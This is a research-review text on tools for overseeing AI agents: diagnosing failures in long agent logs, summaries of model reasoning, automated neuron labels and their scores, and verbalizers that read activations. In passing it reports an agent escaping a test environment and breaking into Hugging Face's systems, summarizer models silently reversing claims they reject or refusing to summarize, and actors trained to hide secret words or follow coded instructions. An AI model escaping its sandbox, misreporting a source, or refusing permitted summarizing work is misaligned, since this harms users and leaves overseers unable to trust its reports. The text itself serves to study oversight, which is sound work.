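Long logs cause trouble partly because judges don't read all of them. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave judges 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The judges could open files and look for evidence, but they tended to settle on a plausible cause early and leave the rest unread.

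The researchers compared two ways of following up on the judge's first diagnosis. In one, they asked the judge to reconsider and verify its answer. In the other, *continual search*, they told it to challenge the answer by looking at evidence it hadn't yet examined. They scored the diagnoses by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of named causes that are correct with the share of true causes that the judge finds. Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.479 after reconsidering and to 0.608 after continual search. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either method, so the instruction to look at new evidence gave it no additional gain.

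Some of the 50 runs failed because the test itself was faulty, such as when the grader didn't match the instructions. Opus 4.8 identified only 5 percent of these faults on its first pass. After one round of further search it identified 50 percent, with no false alarms. An overseer who had accepted the first diagnoses would have tried to fix agents when the problem was in the test.

More searching doesn't always help. On the short logs of Who&When, four rounds of continual search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy as a judge from 51.6 to 43.7 percent. It had already read nearly all of each log, so the prompts to keep searching seem to have pressured it to change correct answers. A changed diagnosis is therefore evidence that the earlier one was wrong only if the judge has read something new.

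Human investigators run into the same problem. Raj and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators analyzed more than 70,000 agent messages and files, and each time they went through the record, they found evidence they had missed before.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

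Some failures have no single right answer about which agent is to blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Correcting either error would save the task. Who&When attributes the failure to the agent that invented the fact, because its error came earlier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute it to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. Whether an analyst's explanation of this log is correct can therefore depend on which rule is used.

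Some errors that look like poor reasoning about causes are due to missing evidence. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 percent of Who&When's cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from the logs, because the logs record only what the agents produced, not what they received. Their own dataset has 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs and instructions and the system's design. A model that could look things up in the full record named the right agent 66 percent of the time and the right step 30 percent of the time. Without the inputs and the information about the system, its accuracy fell to 54 percent for the agent and 17 percent for the step.

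Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases in *DoVer* and found the official answer uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In seven, they could find no clear error at the step marked as the mistake in the dataset. GPT-5's answer matched the official one in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones. Accuracy figures for failure attribution therefore partly measure agreement with debatable answers.

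The DoVer system tests a diagnosis instead of comparing it with a label. A model proposes a cause of failure for each attempt in a log and turns it into a repair, such as a clearer instruction from the coordinating agent. The system then restores the run to the moment before the suspected error, makes the change and lets the agents continue. It does this three times. The diagnosis counts as *validated* if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as *refuted* if the agents carried out the repair in at least two runs but made little or no further progress.

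| Task set | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier general-assistant tasks (63 attempts) | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| General-assistant tasks from Who&When (99) | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Web tasks from Who&When (72) | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |

One refuted diagnosis came from a run on a question about a Florida train's arrival time. The model attributed the failure to the browsing agent being unable to find a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. When DoVer instructed the agent to open it, the agent did so and the run failed again. Many of the inconclusive results came from agents that couldn't carry out the repair. In one, the browsing agent had to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for it, so the test couldn't show whether the diagnosis was correct.

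Testing a repair gives better evidence about why a run failed than reading the log does, but a successful repair doesn't establish that the diagnosed problem was *the* reason for the failure. A clearer instruction might rescue a run that failed for some other reason, and Ma and colleagues found that several different repairs could fix the same failure. A successful repair does identify something that would have helped, which is often all a developer needs.

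Some systems now let the analyst report that the cause of a failure is unknown. The system described in *CARE* (2026), which is designed to improve customer-service agents, replays failures while changing the model, its written instructions or its tools separately. If the replays don't isolate a cause, the system records several causes or "unknown". If it wrongly recorded the model as the cause, developers might train the model to work around a broken tool or a badly calibrated judge. In most of the tests above, the analyst has to name one agent and one step even when the evidence doesn't isolate a cause.

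### Summaries that stand in for the record

Raj and colleagues note that many of their logs came from commercial models that don't reveal their full reasoning, so the real mistake may have happened in reasoning that no judge could see. Users often get only a summary. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer interfaces return summaries of a model's reasoning, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model. The paper also reports that summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning, and that one covered only remarks about formatting the answer and left out all the mathematics.

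Such a summary is one model's explanation of another model's reasoning, and that reasoning may be a poor guide to what caused the answer. An overseer who reads only the summary can't tell whether a gap in the argument comes from the actor or the summarizer. The summarizer may also change the reasoning it reports, which is a greater danger than leaving parts out, since every summary omits something and this does little harm if the important parts remain.

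Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models alter claims that conflict with what they have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, with each document presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One document in each pair made a claim that agreed with what the models took to be true, and the other made the opposite claim in otherwise identical wording. They had 22 model versions from eight families summarize the documents. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a clearly separate disclaimer.

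Every model was less faithful to claims it would reject than to claims it agreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Within model families, the gap was wider for larger models. For Llama 3.1, for example, it was 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 26.1 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The models stayed close to the source on matters of opinion and open scientific questions, where they had no firm view. Weak reading ability can't explain this pattern, since all the models did well on documents they agreed with.

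The gap includes several kinds of failure, some easier to notice than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, but on sensitive topics it refused to write the summary 46.6 percent of the time, which a reader would notice. It reversed the claim without saying so only 1.3 percent of the time. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed 46.9 percent of the claims on such topics. Before developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the figure was 6.2 percent. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this kind of training penalizes repeating a harmful claim much more heavily than misreporting a source.

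Asking the larger models to reason before summarizing widened the gap, from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude Sonnet usually wrote in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. A reader of that reasoning would see a careful assessment of the source and might not notice that the model had stopped doing the task.

These documents were made-up research reports, not agent transcripts, so the rates may not carry over. But a similar conflict could arise in oversight if an agent reasons that it should mislead a user because the rules don't apply to it. The summarizer would then have to restate an argument that its training pushes it to reject. An overseer would want that argument word for word. Without the original, the overseer would have trouble noticing if the summary softened it to "the agent considered how to respond to the user."

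### What a human reviewer can catch

In a study by Ajwani and colleagues, GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers swayed human raters even on commonsense questions, which take no special knowledge to answer. This is a problem when we rely on people to catch models' errors.

Checking the diagnosis of an agent's failure takes far more work. The three experts who labeled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had used, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Before discussing their answers, they were still unsure of 15 to 30 percent of them.

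A reviewer with two minutes can confirm that the quoted step exists and contains a mistake. In the film example, a diagnosis that blamed step 19 would pass this check, because the count there was wrong. To find the actual error, the reviewer would have to open the table from step 12 and redo the assistant's comparison.

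## How does one model label another's neurons, and what do the scores show?

Some explainers start from measurements of the actor's internals instead of a transcript. The simplest kind writes a short label for the text that makes a single neuron *fire*, meaning that its activation is high. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 as the explainer. The actor was GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400 each).

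### Explain, simulate, score

The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron fired at each token. GPT-4 then received the five excerpts in which a neuron had fired most strongly, with its activation beside each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which reused the code, describes this second step.

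GPT-4 can write something plausible about almost any five excerpts, so the team needed a way to score the labels. They gave each label to a *simulator* (also GPT-4), along with new text but no activations, and it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

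Suppose the new text is "The shop opened in 2000", with one token per word, and the same neuron has two candidate labels. The numbers here are invented.

| | The | shop | opened | in | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Prediction from the label "years" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Prediction from the label "shops and trade" | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a mean of 2. Subtracting it turns the real activations into −2, −2, −1, 0 and 5, and the predictions from "years" into −2, −2, −2, −1 and 7. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 + 35 = 45. The squares in the two rows add up to 34 and 62, so the correlation is 45/√(34 × 62), or about 0.98. The same calculation for "shops and trade" gives −18/√(34 × 48), or about −0.45. "Years" scores much higher, but the label "the year 2000" would probably have led to the same predictions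 and the same score, because this text contains no other year.

Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain nothing that a neuron responds to. The team therefore also calculated "top-and-random" scores, which use both random excerpts and those where the neuron fires most strongly. In their review *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note that these scores were more encouraging than those on random text alone.

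OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's labels scored poorly. About 1,700 neurons, a little over half a percent, had labels that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores were also lower in deeper layers and fell sharply when the team labeled neurons in larger models, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on current models.

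A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron has no pattern that fits in a phrase. The second problem seems to have been large. The average top-and-random score in one layer was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. The team then looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, adjusting each combination to suit its label, and the average rose to 0.718. Some of that rise was guaranteed because the procedure picked combinations to raise the score, but the result was still an early sign that single neurons were the wrong thing to label.

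OpenAI warned that even high-scoring labels might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they are "simply describing a correlation". For instance, a neuron that responds to strings of capital letters might fire most strongly on newspaper headlines. GPT-4 would then label it "news", and the label would keep scoring well until someone tested it on a text message written in capitals.

### Testing the best labels

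Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that its neuron fires on the text the label describes and on nothing else. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

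Neurons fired on only 64 percent of the text their labels described (the labels' *precision*), and the labels covered only 50 percent of the text that made the neurons fire (the labels' *recall*). One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire at "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The test counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label that described only a neuron's strong responses would score lower for missing the weak ones. This may explain some of the misses, but it can't explain the false alarms, since a higher threshold would only have produced more of them.

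Among these 300 labels, a higher score from OpenAI's method didn't go with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to see. But Huang and colleagues also worked out how a false label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what this label predicts is wrong. OpenAI's method scored each label on ten excerpts, five chosen because the neuron fires strongly there and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the mistake shows up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of detecting the mistake is about 0.5 percent.

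Vague wording makes labels even harder to refute. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether this label predicts that the neuron will fire on lasagna. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be better than English for stating such claims.

### Cheaper scores and trained explainers

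The research group EleutherAI gives a similar example of a label that is too broad. A feature fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If the label is just "the word 'stop'", the simulator will mark every "stop" and can still have a high correlation.

Members of the group built a pipeline for labeling sparse autoencoder features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no test. A typical feature is inactive on more than 99.99 percent of text, so predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. They replaced the simulator with a judge that has an easier task.

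| Score | What the judge does | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage makes the feature fire | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the highlighted words are the ones where it fires | $676 | 0.69 |

The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The last column is a rank correlation with people's ratings of how well 81 labels fitted the text. The raters could see where each feature had fired, so their ratings measured more than how convincing a label sounded. Using detection and fuzzing together helps, because a label that names the right word but leaves out the context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, as with "stop".

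Paulo and colleagues also found that the choice of examples affects the labels. An explainer given only the passages where a feature fired most strongly wrote specific labels that failed on weaker firing. Given passages from the whole range, it sometimes wrote labels too broad to mean much. Scoring labels only on the strongest passages would have hidden the failures on weaker firing.

The research lab Transluce trained models specifically to label neurons and score the labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a small simulator, which they had also trained, to find the label that best predicted each neuron's activations, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those labels. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 labels for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons, and the researchers again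 used the simulator to pick the best. For one neuron, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. Writing and scoring all the labels cost about $21,000, or less than five cents a neuron.

On 100 neurons, these labels scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for labels by a human expert. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise a label repeatedly to raise its score, so the comparison was fair. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The machine labels still scored higher, but scores evidently depend a good deal on the simulator. OpenAI reported an average of 0.151 in 2023, but it used a different actor and a different simulator, so the 0.61 does not show that labels became four times as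 good.

Choosing labels by score also brings back the problem of training on approval. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could learn to reward wording for reasons no human reader would see. They scored labels mostly on passages where the neuron fired strongly, and in practice they found "bible" neurons that also fired on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Which scores can tell a right label from a wrong one?

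*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the scores used to judge neuron labels. It imagines a neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it covers every picture that makes the neuron fire, but half its predictions are wrong. The label "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat. A sound score should rank "pet" above both.

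They turned this into two checks on a score. The first randomly removes half of the inputs that the right label covers, which mimics a label that is too narrow. The second doubles the set by adding random inputs, which mimics a label that is too broad. The score should go down in both cases. They also used neurons with a known meaning, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, to measure how reliably each score ranked right labels above wrong ones. Only five of the 18 scores they tried passed both checks. The table gives results for four of the 18.

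| Score | Neurons where a too-narrow label scored lower | Neurons where a too-broad label scored lower | Ranking of right labels above wrong ones (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on ordinary text | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation on top-and-random text | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |

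Correlation was the best of all the scores on ordinary text but a poor one on the mixture of top-activating and random excerpts that OpenAI had used. The choice of excerpts caused the poor result, as Huang and colleagues' example of the years would suggest.

The result for balanced accuracy matters because the most common label score today, *AutoInterp*, works in much the same way. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it as follows: a judge writes a label, then predicts which of a set of new passages make the feature fire, and the score is the share it gets right. Researchers usually make half of those passages ones where the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in a thousand, and its label covers all of those passages plus an equal number of others. Only half the passages that fit the label make the feature fire. But only about one in a thousand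 of the passages that don't make it fire fits the label, so a perfect judge would score 0.9995 with this label and 1 with the right one, a difference too small for any realistic test to detect.

Recent AutoInterp scores are high for sparse autoencoder features and low for ordinary neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.565 for neurons in a small conventional model, where guessing would give 0.5. Widening that model raised the score only to 0.667, but neurons in an equally wide model built so that few of them are active at once scored 0.866. Features from good sparse autoencoders reach about 0.90. A single label may be the wrong format for a neuron with several unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a team of agents that split a draft label into its parts, group the parts into separate meanings, and revise each description against the neuron's activations.

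### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Any method for explaining what a network has learned should give a different answer when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected an image classifier's answer. Everything a network has learned is in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. They replaced the weights with random ones and drew the maps again. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

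*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. The result depends partly on the pictures, though. Guided backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. When a picture contains a single object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it.

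In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random code for each word every time it appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between words and activations. Those labels scored near chance, so the scores did depend on that link.

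The scores probably measured something quite simple. A random network scrambles its input but still carries information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on one particular word. A label that names the word is then true, but it isn't evidence of learning. In support of this, Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from the trained models fired on a wider range in later layers. The scores didn't reflect this difference, because the labels "the word 'and'" and "sarcasm" would score the same if they predicted firing equally well.

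Other results limit how far this finding generalizes. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that label scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smaller models. Another team found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from a model trained on chess than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that words are unusual in being both rare and meaningful, so random networks preserve more that is easy to label in language than in chess. They also say their result does not mean that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

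Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder normally learns when each feature fires and which direction in the activations the feature represents. When they kept every direction within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting point, the AutoInterp score fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. This result counts less against autoencoders than it seems to, because each direction could still have a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length, and the autoencoder could still learn when each feature fires. When they fixed the firing patterns at random, only about 30 percent of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

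Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more worrying. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to find them. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while reproducing about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 percent. If real autoencoders behave like this, many accurate labels may belong to units that the actor doesn't use. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

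### When a unit fires and what it does

All the scores so far compare a label with the text that makes a unit fire, so they don't measure what the unit's firing does to the rest of the network. In an example from OpenAI's team, a neuron that fires at periods might cause the rest of the network to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The label "fires at periods" would score well in either case.

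The team did devise a score that brings in the output. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 runs, and compares the effect with that of replacing them with the neuron's average:

1 − (change in output with the predictions) / (change in output with the average).

A score of 1 means that GPT-2's output stays the same when the predicted activations replace the real ones. This score took a lot of computation, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. But even the replacement score only measures whether the predictions are accurate enough to keep the output the same, and doesn't test any claim about what the neuron contributes.

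Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 uses neurons in the way their labels describe. If GPT-2 uses a neuron to represent years, changing the neuron's activation should change the year in the answer. For example, if the researchers set the neuron to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" while GPT-2 processes "The year after 2023 is", the answer should change to 2001. They ran swaps like this on groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept changed the answers about as often as random neurons did, though those with labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Neurons that the researchers picked by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words did far better than either the labelled or the random neurons.

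Part of this failure comes from labeling single neurons, since the researchers found no task in which changing just one neuron changed the answer. But they did find influential groups of neurons by measurement. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect. GPT-4's labels didn't identify these groups, and using the labels to decide which neurons to edit usually worked no better than choosing at random.

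Paulo and colleagues tried writing labels for effects instead. They altered a feature while the actor wrote, and had an explainer describe how the text changed. Their *intervention score* is the average of

log p(label | text written with the feature altered) − log p(label | ordinary text),

where p is the probability that a judge model assigns to the label after reading the text. The score is high if the altered text makes the label much easier to guess. They compared only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough push can make the actor repeat the same words endlessly, which is very easy to describe. Labels for trained features scored higher than labels for random ones, so this score passes a version of the randomization check.

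Features whose effects were easy to describe were slightly more likely to have poor labels of the usual kind, which are based on the text that makes a feature fire. One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but no simple description covered the text that made it fire. An explainer that looked only at that text would have written a vague label, and a researcher might have overlooked the feature despite its clear effect.

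Scores that involve changing the actor can also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether editing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still treating Parisians as French speakers. Fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and ones with random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some combination will often produce the edit, whatever the individual features represent.

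A high label score is therefore evidence that the label predicts when a unit fires on text like the test text. Suppose an explainer labels a feature "deception" and the label scores 0.95. The feature may fire whenever the actor reads about a lie, such as in a detective novel, but have no effect on whether the actor lies to its user. Testing for that effect would require an intervention like the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento".

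## When a model reads another's activations, whose knowledge does it report?

A neuron label describes one unit across many texts, but an overseer puzzled by a single answer may want to know what the actor's whole state contained at one moment. A *verbalizer* is an explainer that receives an activation and describes it in words. Because a verbalizer is itself a language model with its own knowledge, a correct description may come mostly from that knowledge rather than from the activation.

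### Putting an activation in place of a word

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers. If the actor and the second model have the same design, an activation from the actor has the same length as one of the second model's lists. Researchers can therefore give the second model a prompt such as "The country of origin of x" and replace its numbers for x with an activation from the actor. The second model continues as though it had read a word there. If the actor was reading about paella, the second model might complete the sentence with "Spain".

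*Patchscopes* and *SelfIE*, two methods from 2024, need no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the actor. *LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, fine-tuned the copy to answer questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone it would take. *Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), broadened this training to about a million examples. Besides the LatentQA questions, the resulting oracles also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive, and to predict up to 20 tokens immediately before or after those the activations came from.

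| Method | Training | What researchers insert | What they can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | None, if the verbalizer is a copy of the actor | One activation | A question, or a sentence to complete |
| LatentQA | Questions about a chatbot's instructions | The activations of a whole passage at one layer | Questions, mostly like those in training |
| Activation oracles | The same questions, plus classification and prediction of nearby text | One or more activations, from various layers | Any question |

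The oracles also differ in how the activation goes in. Karvonen and colleagues add the actor's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, which gives

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The added part is always exactly as long as h, so activations from different layers all arrive at the same scale. When the researchers tried overwriting h instead, the activations grew far too large during training.

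Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles mainly on actors with trained-in secrets. Twenty of these actors had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the actor's internals. Other actors followed coded instructions in their prompts without admitting it, and the oracle scored 59 percent on these, compared with 52 percent for the best such method. Given the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, an oracle could also identify what the fine-tuning was about, such as risky financial advice. On three of four tasks, the oracles matched or beat all earlier methods, including those that only prompt the actor. They warned, though, that the oracles often guess wrong and will usually give an answer even when their confidence is low.

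### What the text alone could have told the verbalizer

Suppose an actor is given the word "paella" and the verbalizer, reading the actor's activation, outputs "Spain". The activation may have encoded Spain, or it may have encoded only "paella" and the verbalizer may have supplied the country from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these possibilities. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it only by looking inside the actor.

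Li and colleagues began with a set of fact questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. The questions cover a country's currency, a dish's country, an athlete's sport and position, a product's maker and a star's constellation. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that received the input text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only model and the LatentQA verbalizer both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

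The comparison favored the verbalizers. For Patchscopes, Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of inserting each activation into every layer and accepting a right answer from any of them, which gave it 32 chances per question on Llama. They also counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which put the text-only model at a disadvantage because it tended to be wordy. But Patchscopes gave unstable results. When they reran it with their released code, its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still below the text-only score.

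The verbalizer could tie with the text-only model without working from the text. To test whether it could have recovered the text from the activations, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the actor's input from them, a task called *text inversion*. The model recovered the text almost word for word when it had the activations of every token. With only the last token's activations, it kept the form of the text but lost the details. For example, it changed the stadium a team moved to in 2005 from Pizza Hut Park to the Emirates Stadium.

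They then had an ordinary Llama answer the fact questions from the reconstructed text. It averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of question when the text was recovered from all the activations, the same as LatentQA. When the text was recovered from a single activation, it averaged about 0.31 with the better of two inverters, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. So text recoverable from the activations could account for all of LatentQA's performance on these questions and much of Patchscopes'.

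Every test of a verbalizer should therefore include a control, an explainer that answers the same questions from the actor's text without seeing its activations. Researchers should credit the verbalizer only with what it adds to the control's answers.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

Another weakness of the fact questions is that the actor and the verbalizer have learned the same facts. Li and colleagues therefore invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned actors on 500 biographies and interviews per person, but did not train the verbalizer on them. They then gave the actor only "My name is" and a name, and had the verbalizer complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x".

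The facts came in three versions. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, the names and most of the facts are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives the share of correct answers about the country, with Llama 3.1 8B as both actor and verbalizer.

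| Facts the actor learned | Facts that count as right | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | Plausible | not tested | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third row suggests that LatentQA was inferring the country from the name, even though it seems to report what the actor had learned on the plausible facts. When the actor had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the verbalizer still gave the country that the name suggests 94 percent of the time, and the country the actor had learned 3 percent of the time.

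Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was answering from its own knowledge. The shuffled facts alone don't quite establish this, because the actor was also a Llama model and probably still associated the name with Pakistan. The activation may have carried that association along with the name, or instead of the new fact. The fantasy version avoids this problem because Gravos Brixuna is an invented name with no prior associations. In that version, the verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes, although the actor completed 50 to 92 percent of the facts, depending on the attribute, when the researchers prompted it directly.

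One could also reasonably object that the zeros may reflect information missing from the activations rather than a failure of the verbalizer. An actor can process "My name is Gravos Brixuna" without representing Veloria, so its activations may have contained little about the country. In a follow-up with more people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, simple linear classifiers trained on the activations were right only 18 to 38 percent of the time.

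Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the verbalizer on the fantasy facts and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. LatentQA scored 0.12 to 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes scored 0.24 to 0.50. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses among a few options, but even the guesses must have come from the verbalizer's training, since the words were not in the actor's. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a verbalizer can attribute its own knowledge to the actor.

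Using an unrelated model as the verbalizer mostly fails for now, so it doesn't yet solve the problem. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LatentQA's score on currencies fell from 0.79 to zero. Verbalizers currently work best as copies of the actor, but the two models then share the most knowledge, so a right answer is least informative about whose knowledge the verbalizer is reporting.

### Oracles under the same controls

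Karvonen and colleagues knew of an earlier version of this study and built their own set of invented people with shuffled facts. Their oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained copy, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The oracles picked up some of the actors' knowledge but missed most of it, since the actors answered over 80 percent of open questions about these people correctly.

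Secret words give stronger evidence, because the word never appears in the text and the oracle's own knowledge can't reveal which word an actor is hiding. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out that without activations the oracle would receive identical prompts for all 20 actors, so it could be right at most one time in 20. The four oracles they tested were right 22 to 43 percent of the time when they answered freely.

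Actors with trained-in secrets are unusual, however, and fine-tuning may leave a strong, easily read trace. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on models that were reasoning through ordinary problems. In one set, about half of the oracle's answers were generic. For example, it reported that the model was uncertain about its calculations, an answer that would fit almost any arithmetic problem. When the oracle was more specific, it was often wrong. During a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, it reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

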